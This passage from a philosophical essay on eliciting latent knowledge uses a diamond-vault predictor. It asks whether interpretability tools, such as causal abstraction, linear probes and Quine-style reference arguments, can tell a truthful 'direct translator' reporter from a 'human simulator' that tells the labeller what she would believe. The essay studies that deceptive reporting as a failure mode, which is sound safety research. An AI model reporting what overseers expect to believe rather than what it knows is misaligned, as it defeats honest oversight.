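A dictionary that pairs "The diamond is there" with n₁ reproduces three of the four labels. One that pairs it with n₃, the state for the egg, reproduces all four, so training selects n₃. If the fourth label were corrected, training would select n₁ instead, and few states match a large number of correct labels by coincidence. But a larger predictor has more states, so more of them can match by coincidence. One of those states may be the predictor's representation of what people will believe, which the second-hand simulator reads.

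More labels do nothing to rule out a reporter that makes a new dictionary for each case. This reporter first works out what the labeller would say. If she would say "yes", it pairs "The diamond is there" with some node that is 1, and if she would say "no", with some node that is 0. Then it reads the node and reports it accurately. This works whenever the predictor has one node at 1 and another at 0, which a large network nearly always will. In his completeness theorem, the logician Kurt Gödel proved the much more general result that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

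The made-to-order reporter gives the same answers as the human simulator by changing dictionaries between answers, so that each answer correctly reports the predictor's state according to the dictionary used for it. This differs from Quine's rival manuals, each of which is a single scheme for a whole language, and a developer could reasonably forbid it. But forbidding it wouldn't rule out dictionaries that are fixed but scrambled, like the one that translates eggs as diamonds.

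One remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers. The developer asks it about a particular part of the network and grades its answer against what the researchers concluded about that part. The reporter's score then depends on the network's structure, which labels about the diamond don't describe. But the reporter will also copy any systematic mistakes the researchers make, and the field would have to advance a long way before researchers could label enough of a large network. The regress also remains, because we would still need to explain what makes the researchers' dictionary right.

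Another remedy is to record how each state came about. The name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Similarly, a developer who is about to train a network on cats can watch for a state that starts responding to cats, and then track it as the network grows.

This could help even in the small vault with the window. Suppose the developers first trained the predictor on a vault where a blind sometimes covered the window. With the blind down, the diamond could be on the shelf but out of view, so the predictor needed to represent its presence and its visibility separately. If the node that tracked the diamond later became d₁, its history would be a reason to call it the diamond node. Quine's thesis covers truths about the past, so he couldn't dismiss this history as outside its scope. He could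 still ask why a node's earlier role should decide what it means now. Somebody also has to name the node when it first appears, although fewer names fit it at that stage.

### What it takes to run an algorithm

Researchers often start instead with an algorithm whose variables already have names, and check whether the network runs it. If the predictor runs an algorithm that first determines whether the diamond is there and then forecasts the view, the state that corresponds to the first variable looks like the predictor's belief about the diamond.

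The theory of causal abstraction defines what "runs" means. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it requires a mapping τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a mapping ω from changes to the network to changes to the algorithm. For every change i that ω covers,

τ(the network's state after change i) = the algorithm's state after change ω(i)

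Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change first and then running the algorithm.

Their main example is a task that psychologists set for children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. Two simple circuits solve it:

- **Two-step circuit:** B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.
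- **One-step circuit:** D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, D₂ is computed from all four objects at once and is 1 if the answer is yes, and the circuit outputs D₂.

The one-step circuit has no node for whether the second pair matches. But anyone can recover that information by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal:

| First pair | Second pair | D₁ | D₂ (the answer) | B₂, recovered as "D₁ = D₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
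| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches | Doesn't | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't | Matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mapping also matches changes to one circuit with changes to the other. To set B₂ to 0, the engineer rewires D₂ so that it is always the opposite of D₁. The recovered B₂ is then 0, and the output is the same as the two-step circuit's with B₂ set to 0. So the one-step circuit runs its own algorithm and, under this mapping, the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people will feel strongly that it doesn't really run the two-step algorithm.

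The same construction works for a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Suppose the camera shows the opposite of the truth whenever a thief tampers with it. Let d be 1 if the diamond is there, w be 1 if the camera works, and v be 1 if the forecast shows a diamond. One predictor computes d and w, then forecasts a diamond if d = w. Another computes w, computes v in a single step from all its inputs, and has no node for d. But d is 1 exactly when w = v, so under the same kind of mapping the second predictor also has a diamond variable.

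A reporter that compares w with v will answer every question about the diamond as the second predictor's forecasts require. It isn't clear whether the reporter has read the predictor's belief or drawn a conclusion that the predictor never drew. The reporter is a direct translator if the comparison belongs to the mapping, but not if it is the reporter's own reasoning, and the wiring is the same either way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that when an algorithm and a network agree under matching changes, this alone doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

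### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such cases are rare, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

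In one search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each variable. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm, that passed every test of swapping values between inputs. In the other, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else deleted. They found 85 such parts, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Most of the explanations contradicted one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

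When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 8 to 3,700 mappings by the first method and from 38 to 910,000 readings by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network with more to do should have fewer spare neurons. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which have a great deal to do, have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can enumerate the explanations in models of that size.

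The researchers knew every weight in the network, so the 45,543 explanations don't result from missing evidence about it. But some of them are probably false, because the whole network may not rely on a part that can compute XOR alone. A stricter test would also measure what the deleted neurons normally contribute. Méloux and colleagues suggest tests along these lines, and say that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one in their experiments.

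### Any algorithm in any network

The trouble gets much worse if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network then runs any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
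- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how this is possible. Since a layer's state identifies the input, a flexible enough mapping can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and select a state that produces the right output. The match then comes from the mapping, much as it came from the made-to-order dictionary.

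Their experiments also included networks that can't do the task. They trained mappings so that swapping part of a network's state between two inputs would have the effect that a given algorithm predicts, then measured how often it did on new pairs of inputs. For the task with two pairs of objects, flexible mappings succeeded over 80% of the time on a network with random weights. They also tested small language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable represents which person is giving. Flexible mappings reached 100% on untrained language models.

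An untrained model hasn't learned to track who has the mango, so a perfect score can't show that a model represents the giver. However, the mappings failed on names that Sutter and colleagues hadn't used to train them. The theorem also guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can find it. In the task with pairs, even the flexible mappings stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable.

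Hilary Putnam and John Searle made an older version of this argument. They claimed that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run programs that nobody would attribute to them. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also cause one another to change in the way the program specifies. The 2025 theorem is stronger because its mappings already meet this causal requirement. A defender of the direct translator who says that the reporter "has the right causal structure" must therefore say which mappings are allowed.

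### Simple mappings

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which take weighted sums of a layer's activations, as probes do. In the experiments on language models, linear mappings did well only as the model itself learned the task, so they seemed to reflect something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively persuasive but admitted that they couldn't justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can perform part of the task themselves.

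Geiger and colleagues give one factual reason to prefer linear mappings, that later parts of a system can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. But ease is a matter of degree, and researchers have trained small networks that store sequences in patterns no linear mapping recovers. A rule that allowed only linear mappings would imply that those networks don't represent the sequences they repeat.

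In the vault with the lying camera, the rule at first gives a clear answer. No weighted sum of w and v can distinguish "equal" from "unequal", so the predictor without a node for d has no diamond variable. Now suppose it also has a node u that is 1 when w and v are both 1. Then

d = 1 − w − v + 2u

and the rule credits the predictor with a diamond variable after all. This happens even if u has no outgoing connections and the predictor never uses it. It would be odd if a node that does nothing could give the predictor a belief about the diamond.

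Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that this can happen in real models. They start with an imaginary language model that has one extra neuron, which records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and affects nothing. The model also has a direction in its activations that makes it choose "are" over "is". A linear mapping can combine the neuron and the direction into one feature. When an experimenter copies this feature from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the model becomes more likely to continue with "are". Only the mapping connects gender to verb number, but the result makes it look as if the model uses plural verbs for women.

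They call such a combination a parasite feature. They proved that a linear mapping can create one whenever the network's states separate cleanly enough, and that rotations, which are more limited, can too under stricter conditions. They then used a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find the false rule about women and plural verbs in a real language model.

Sutter and colleagues' second example is Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time. A plausible hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a feature that controlled the answer in this way. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained it, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong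 evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

This matters for the fixed-video test if the engineer finds the "diamond" direction by searching for one that changes the reporter's answer when she swaps it. The search might combine a direction that separates safe diamonds from stolen ones with another that pushes the reporter towards "no". The reporter would then look like a direct translator even if it never normally uses the first direction. She can guard against this by deleting the direction she found and checking whether the reporter's ordinary answers get worse. The result is a fact about the network that she can get without translating anything.

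### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. On their view, if a mapping gives an engineer perfect control over a network in the algorithm's terms, the network runs the algorithm, however contrived the mapping is. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in situations they haven't observed, and contrived mappings, like the ones that failed on new names, are bad at this.

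Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who has solved the task with pairs of shapes and faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she only has to recognise whether the arrows match, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. So we should expect her to succeed with arrows the first time. They also cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how language models handle altered tasks, such as a question about prices that switches to an unfamiliar currency.

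The two predictors in the vault with the lying camera differ in the same way. Suppose robbers start tunnelling under the pedestal, and the developers retrain both predictors on footage of this from a working camera. The predictor with a node for d can learn that tunnelling sets d to 0, and its forecasts for a lying camera will then be right too. The other computes v in one step from all its inputs, so it may have to learn about tunnelling separately for the lying camera. The next batch of footage could therefore disprove the claim that a predictor has a diamond variable.

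Quine could accept all of this, since it concerns what a system is disposed to do. But Geiger and colleagues don't claim that prediction will pick out one class of mappings for every purpose. They expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and networks and between tasks, and to depend on what people want explained. A statement such as "this mapping predicts how the network will handle tunnels" is true or false regardless of what anyone wants explained. Anyone who adds that the mapping is therefore the correct translation is adopting a rule about which facts make a translation correct.

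Calling anything a mistake involves a similar choice, as with the reporter that never checked one corner of the vault. If a network runs the two-step algorithm except on one pair of objects, an algorithm that includes the exception describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the less accurate description might still be preferable because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the error. An engineer could look for such a tendency, but simplicity depends partly on which terms one starts with.

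### Standards for belief

Some philosophers would rather ask directly what makes a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for belief in language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want researchers to apply the criteria together because earlier experiments showed the limits of relying on one at a time.

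Taken in their ordinary senses, the criteria would rule out most of the bad dictionaries. The made-to-order dictionary isn't uniform, because it pairs the same sentence with different nodes in different cases. The egg dictionary won't stay accurate for long. A parasite feature fails the use criterion, and so does the node u when nothing depends on it.

An engineer can test use without translating anything, by deleting a state and watching what happens. Testing accuracy and coherence does require a translation, because a node with the value 1 is neither accurate nor inaccurate until somebody pairs it with a sentence. But this needn't restart the regress, because she can propose a whole dictionary and score it on all four criteria at once. She doesn't have to know the dictionary is right before testing it, just as a codebreaker can try a key without knowing it will work.

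The scores are facts about the predictor and the dictionary, but they don't include how much weight each criterion should get when two dictionaries do well on different ones. For instance, a dictionary that makes the predictor's beliefs more accurate may make them less coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their criteria as a balance between theoretical considerations and practical constraints, which is a sensible way to design a measurement. Quine would add that if two dictionaries strike that balance equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

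Geiger and colleagues use a different test, based on earlier work by Harding. Under it, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. In the small vault, d₁ passes this test as a representation of both the diamond and the view to come. It matches both, the predictor uses it to make the forecast, and if an engineer sets it to 0 while the diamond is there, it is wrong about both.

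Like the mirror constraint, restricting the mapping can't help, because the two descriptions match part for part and differ only in the label for d₁. So even if every network ran exactly one algorithm, somebody would still have to name the variables.

Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and name the states in between by working out what they represent from their connections to those inputs and outputs. The regress can reasonably stop there for the predictor, because its inputs and outputs include video that the owner can watch. In the SmartVault, this method rules out the egg dictionary, and it favours reading a state as "the diamond is gone" if the state leads to video of an empty pedestal once the screen rips. In the small vault, it doesn't settle whether a state represents the diamond or the view, because the video never distinguishes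 them.

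## Does reading the model's state settle what that state refers to?

Suppose an engineer has shown that a reporter reads the very states that the predictor uses to keep track of the vault. The owner still needs to know what those states are about. Christiano and colleagues touch on this in a footnote, where they describe direct translation as a journey in two stages:

predictor's nodes → reality → labeller's nodes

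They leave both arrows unspecified but suggest that a better philosophical understanding of them might be one way to solve ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one.

Reference is the relation between a term and the thing it stands for. The footnote assumes that the predictor's states have some real relation of this kind to diamonds and thieves. Quine thought that many assignments of things to terms would work equally well, and he had a simple method for producing them.

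### Three places and one diamond

The recipe uses a proxy function, a one-to-one rule that replaces each object with another. Suppose the diamond in a vault could be on the pedestal, on a shelf or in a thief's pack. The predictor has three nodes, a, b and c, one for each place, and sets one of them to 1. We can treat "a is 1" as a sentence in which the node names a place and the value 1 means that the diamond is there.

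A permuted scheme gives each place a proxy: the shelf for the pedestal, the pack for the shelf, and the pedestal for the pack. Each node now names the proxy of the place it named before, and the value 1 means "is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond" instead of "holds the diamond".

| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Permuted scheme | True when the diamond is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is 1 | The pedestal holds the diamond | The shelf is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond | On the pedestal |
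| b is 1 | The shelf holds the diamond | The pack is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond | On the shelf |
| c is 1 | The pack holds the diamond | The pedestal is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond | In the pack |

In the first row, the shelf is the proxy of the pedestal and of nothing else. So the shelf is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond exactly when the pedestal holds it. If we write f(x) for the proxy of x, the general rule is

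f(x) is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond ⇔ x holds the diamond

Longer sentences also keep their truth values under the permuted scheme. If the predictor represents two places as next to each other, "are next to each other" means "are the proxies of two places that are next to each other" under this scheme. "Some place holds the diamond" keeps its truth value because every place is the proxy of exactly one other.

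The objects can be arbitrarily strange. Quine suggested that a cat's name could refer to the whole universe minus the cat. In Richard's (2020) German example, the word for cats refers to undetached cat parts, the word for dogs refers to undetached dog parts, and the interpretations of the other words change to match.

Switching schemes doesn't change any weight or activation. If the engineer patches node a from 1 to 0, the forecast changes in the same way under either scheme, and the node has the same training history under both. When researchers find several circuits that fit one network, those circuits assign different functions to some of the nodes. By contrast, the ordinary and permuted schemes differ only in the referents they assign to the network's states, so there is no mechanistic difference between them.

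### The diamond, the light and the image

She could look outside the network instead. Light from the pedestal reaches the camera, and the predictor uses the footage to set node a. Light from the shelf helps to set node b. Anyone who thinks a term refers to what causes its use will reject the permuted scheme, because the shelf doesn't cause node a to be 1. *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (1994) makes a related objection to Quine, that proxy functions don't preserve the terms' relations to experience.

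The engineer can confirm where the light comes from, but tracing it can't show her that terms refer to their causes. That claim is a theory of reference, and she needs it before the light's source can be evidence for either scheme.

If she accepts some theory of this kind, mechanism can help with the further question of what the node tracks. The diamond reflects light, the light produces an image in the camera, and the image affects the node. The node might track the diamond, the light or the image, and when it should be 1 depends on which of these it tracks. The table assumes that the predictor can learn of each event from the planned actions or from earlier footage.

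| Event | Node tracks the diamond | Node tracks the light entering the lens | Node tracks the recorded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the diamond and holds a perfect picture in front of the lens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A thief takes the diamond and plays old footage into the recorder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A cloth falls over the lens, and the diamond stays put | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The recorder breaks, and the diamond stays put | 1 | 1 | 0 |

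A node that takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1 tracks the diamond. None of these things can happen in the small vault with the window, so the node would have the same value in all three columns.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1986 essay "Misrepresentation" discusses the near and far causes of a creature's internal states. If a creature can detect something in only one way, its internal state matches the nearby signal at least as well as the distant thing. If it can detect the thing in several ways, the thing is present each time the state occurs, but no single signal is. A predictor that learns about the diamond from two cameras and a pressure plate is an example of the second case.

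A critic can still say that the state represents a list of signals: this image, or that one, or a certain reading on the plate. Dretske's answer was that a creature that keeps learning can always add another signal, so there is no fixed list for the state to represent. This answer works less well for a predictor whose training has finished, because its weights determine which inputs turn the node on. Nobody could write that list down, but it will never change. Dretske's answer would have to rely on the training period, when the list did change.

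Forecasting also raises a problem for causal theories of reference that seeing doesn't. Some of the predictor's nodes concern where the diamond will be in an hour, and nothing that happens then can cause a node's value now. A causal theorist would have to trace the connection indirectly. One way is through training, when later footage corrected the predictor's earlier forecasts. Another is through the nodes for the diamond's current location, which the nodes for its future location depend on.

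In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a thief swaps a diamond for an atom-perfect replica. This raises the finer question of whether a state is about this diamond or about any diamond exactly like it. The light, the image and the weight are unchanged after the swap. If the predictor tracks each object along its path, it has a state for the original diamond, which now represents it as being in the thief's pack, and a reporter can read this off. But a predictor might only record what kind of atom is at each point at each moment. Its description of the pedestal would then be the same before and after the swap, and a reporter would have to work out the theft from the whole sequence of states. So the predictor's internal organisation affects whether it has a state for the owner's own diamond.

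### Drawing lines back to a shared cause

Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, thought one creature's responses could never settle which cause they were about, and that a second creature was needed. Two people respond to something and also to each other's responses. If we trace the causes of both people's responses backwards, the causal chains meet at what they are talking about. Davidson called this triangulation. Finding the latest common cause of a camera's reading and a pressure plate's has the same structure, but that method is for sorting plans, while Davidson was explaining what makes a thought about one thing and not another.

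His idea has an awkward consequence for the vault. The owner watches the same footage that the predictor receives, so their nearest shared cause is the recording. Triangulation would then make the predictor's state about the image, which suits the human simulator reading. The owner could get a better result by sending somebody to stand in the vault. That person would see the diamond directly, so the nearest cause she shared with the predictor would be the diamond itself. If Davidson is right, labels from people in the vault might therefore affect what the predictor's states are about, as well as correct mistakes.

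Unlike Davidson, Quine kept the stimulus at the speaker's own nerve endings, partly because he found the notion of a shared situation too vague. The vagueness is a problem because the front of the diamond, the whole diamond, and the diamond together with its pedestal are all roughly where the lines meet.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam argued that no appeal to causes can rescue reference. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument from the way a detective might introduce a name. The detective says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other, and the name then refers to whoever did those things. This works because the detective's other words already refer to something. Putnam's argument extends the method to every word at once:

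1. The only thing that fixes what our words refer to is our intention that our whole theory should come out true.
2. Almost any world contains enough things for some assignment of them to our words to make the theory true. In fact there will be countless such assignments.
3. So an ideal theory could hardly be false, whatever the world was like.

Lewis found this conclusion incredible and took it as proof that something else must constrain reference.

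The predictor would have the same problem if a correspondence with reality only had to make its states true. Such a correspondence would nearly always exist, so saying that the predictor corresponds to reality would mean very little. The footnote sets a stricter condition, that the correspondence must be the one that causes the predictions to be good. The permuted scheme doesn't seem to meet it, because what is on the shelf does nothing to make node a useful for forecasting the pedestal.

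Putnam replied that all such proposals are just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "Each node refers to the place whose light sets it". We can reinterpret this sentence along with the others, so that "light from x sets the node" means "x is the proxy of a place whose light sets the node". The shelf is the proxy of the pedestal, and light from the pedestal sets node a, so the added sentence is true in the permuted scheme, where node a refers to the shelf.

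Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires the referents to be the actual causes, not just that a sentence about causes be true under some reading. Someone can always ask what "causes" refers to in that reply, and then ask again about the next reply. Lewis conceded that nobody can win an argument under those rules. But the person who keeps losing may still have correctly described how words refer, using words that refer in that way.

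This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it costs the owner less than it costs most people.

Lewis's reply means giving up the common assumption that people's intentions decide what their words refer to. But nobody had any intentions about what the predictor's nodes should refer to.

### Natural referents

Lewis thought causal theories of reference fail in some cases, so he didn't want to rely on causes alone. He preferred a constraint on the referents themselves, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis thought those few are the most eligible referents, and that eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in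 his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate, though Lewis could still refer to it. As *Lewis on magnetism* summarises the theory, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making true the sentences that speakers accept and giving their terms natural referents.

The permuted scheme does badly by this standard. A shelf is as natural as a pedestal, but "is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond" is a much less natural property than "holds the diamond".

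Naturalness might even decide whether d₁ in the small vault stands for the diamond or for the upcoming view. If both readings make all the predictor's states true, a follower of Lewis could say that d₁ refers to the diamond because diamonds are the more natural kind. Diamonds share a crystal structure, while views of a diamond through a window share only an appearance, which a piece of glass could also have.

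Van Fraassen points out in *Putnam's Paradox*, a later paper that shares Lewis's main title, that the solution requires the metaphysical assumption that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones. The solution also suits some of the owner's questions better than those about tampering, because "tampering" covers tape on a lens, a screen with a picture on it and a corrupted memory chip, which have little in common physically.

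More importantly for the two reporters, the constraint isn't about mechanism. Lewis says that it concerns the referents, not the speech and thought of those who refer or their causal connections to the world. If naturalness is what makes "diamond" the right reading of d₁, the facts that make it right aren't facts about how the predictor or the reporter works.

### White feet and rabbit ears

Rabbit parts are harder to exclude as referents than permuted places. Williams (2007) notes in *Gavagai again* that when someone says "rabbit", the cause usually involves the rabbit's parts and momentary stages as well as the rabbit, so a causal theory of reference doesn't obviously favour any one of them. The same problem arises for a diamond and its parts.

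Gareth Evans tried to exclude the parts in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by looking at how words combine. Suppose that "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. Evans asked what "white" would then apply to, and Williams sets out three answers, each of which fails:

- **All white things:** a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white rabbit, because the foot is white and is a rabbit part.
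- **All parts of white rabbits:** "white rabbit" now comes out right, but "white house" doesn't.
- **All parts of white things:** white houses come out right, but a white foot is a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

Evans admitted that he had tested only some plausible schemes and hadn't shown that every scheme must fail. Williams therefore built rival schemes in more detail. In one, "rabbit" applies to momentary stages, and a stage lasts through time by having counterparts at other times. In another, it applies to point-sized parts, which extend through space by having counterparts at other places.

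The stage scheme can handle some of the sentences that seemed to refute it. It can account for the past tense, which Evans had worried about, because "There was a rabbit running" can be true if a rabbit stage ran at some earlier time. Williams thinks a Quinean can also handle counting, by counting stages as one rabbit whenever they are counterparts of one another. A hutch with one rabbit in it all Tuesday would then contain one rabbit, despite containing endlessly many stages.

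One drawback of these schemes is that the stage scheme needs a basic relation to link the stages of a single rabbit, and the scheme with point-sized parts needs a further one to link the parts. Williams also covers only a fragment of English. He doesn't think anyone can prove that the schemes agree on every sentence, though such a proof is possible for proxy functions.

Evans thought simplicity should count against such schemes, and that words should apply to objects whose boundaries the speaker is sensitive to. An engineer could test whether the predictor is sensitive to the diamond's boundaries by changing the state that puts one corner of the diamond on the pedestal and seeing whether the predictor moves the whole stone or only the corner. If a single state moves the whole stone, the predictor is treating the diamond as a unit. A Quinean could still describe that state as being about parts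 that always move together, so the test supports "diamond" only if Evans was right about boundaries. Even so, the test would provide a mechanistic fact that bears on the choice, which the permuted places did not.

Jerry Fodor looked for the answer in the inferences a speaker accepts. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he considered a language with words for both rabbits and ears. A part of a rabbit's ear is also a part of the rabbit, so if both words applied to parts, a speaker should be willing to apply both words to it. Speakers refuse, and Fodor took this as evidence that they mean rabbits.

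Critics replied that Fodor had assumed a rival scheme must assign the same sort of thing to every word. A mixed scheme could let "rabbit" apply to lasting parts of rabbits and "ear" to momentary stages of ears. Nothing is both lasting and momentary, so the speaker is right to refuse to apply both words to one thing. Fodor's test also requires us to know which of the speaker's expressions means that two descriptions apply to the same thing, and Quine's rival linguists disagree about that. An engineer would face the same problem if she looked in the predictor for the operation that combines two descriptions of one object.

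### Which disagreements would cost the owner his diamond?

The owner may not need any of these replies to succeed. If we read the predictor's node a as referring to the shelf, and reinterpret the labeller's English by the same proxy function, her word "pedestal" also refers to the shelf. In the footnote's terms, the first arrow now leads from node a to the shelf, and the second from the shelf to "pedestal". The two changes cancel out, so the dictionary still pairs node a with "pedestal", and the reporter gives the same answers as before.

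Quine thought that people should take their own language at face value, so that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, whatever those are. If the owner does this and permutes only the predictor, he gets clumsy reports such as "The shelf is the proxy of the place that holds the diamond", but they are true exactly when the plain reports would be. He would go wrong only if he permuted the places without adjusting the predicate. The result wouldn't be a rival scheme, because it wouldn't fit the facts. He would read node a as "The shelf holds the diamond" when the diamond was on the pedestal.

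Quine considered indeterminacy of reference trivial and indisputable. His controversial claim was that two translation manuals could fit all the facts and still conflict over whole sentences. If two such manuals led to opposite answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?", the owner would have a serious problem. Quine accepted that he couldn't offer a real example, because nobody is going to translate an unknown language from scratch twice.

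Philosophers have constructed artificial examples of rival translation manuals. Gerald Massey's manual translates every sentence as its opposite, swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats each assertion as a denial. If a speaker asserts that the diamond is there and the lights are on, the manual translates this as a denial that the diamond is gone or the lights are off. This manual conflicts with the ordinary one on every sentence, but the diamond's owner learns the same thing from either, provided he knows whether the speaker is asserting or denying. Quine objected that there was no reason to swap assertion and denial.

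Bostrom has a similar example, a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program could still be very profitable, because a secretary could delete the extra words. He uses it to show that a translation manual can be useful without preserving truth, but it also shows how easily a user can undo a systematic reversal.

Quine was more impressed by an example of Edwin Levy's about geometry. A description of curved space with rigid rulers can predict the same measurements as a description of flat space in which rulers stretch and shrink. Translation manuals based on the two descriptions could disagree about how far the diamond is from the wall but still agree on whether it is inside the vault, since stretching a room doesn't move anything out of it.

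A manual would have to depart much further from the ordinary translation to give the owner the opposite answer about an ordinary theft. It might translate the predictor's state as meaning that the diamond is still on the pedestal, but nobody can see, touch or weigh it any more, and an exact duplicate has appeared in the thief's pack. This translation fits all the footage the predictor will ever forecast, and it makes "yes" the answer to the owner's question. But Quine's argument from rival physical theories needs two translations that work about equally well and are awkward in different places, whereas here nearly all the awkwardness is in the translation with the duplicate.

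An owner who asked a second question would also be hard to deceive with the manual. If he asked whether he could pick the diamond up or sell it, the manual's answer would have to be "no", because he could try and see what happened. The human simulator's answer would still be "yes", since a person fooled by the footage would expect to be able to do both. The Alignment Research Center wants a reporter that can answer questions about a whole network of related concepts. Being able to ask such follow-up questions is a reason to want one even if Quine was right.

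More convincing pairs of manuals exist in borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine somebody replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. The predictor might record the path of every atom. One manual could translate its final state as "The owner's diamond is in the vault" and another as "The owner's diamond has gone", and neither would be noticeably more awkward. Christiano and colleagues call this a non-central example of robbery, and they count a reporter as failing only if its answer is unambiguously wrong. Even if the owner had watched every atom go, he might not know whether his diamond was still in the vault.

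Bostrom distinguishes large-scale indeterminacy, in which correct translation manuals differ radically, from small differences in the details. He found no good argument for or against Quine's thesis but thought the degree of indeterminacy was probably not very high. The examples fit that guess. Massey's manual differs radically but is easy to reverse, Levy's leaves the diamond where it is, and people who speak the same language disagree about the slow replacement of atoms.
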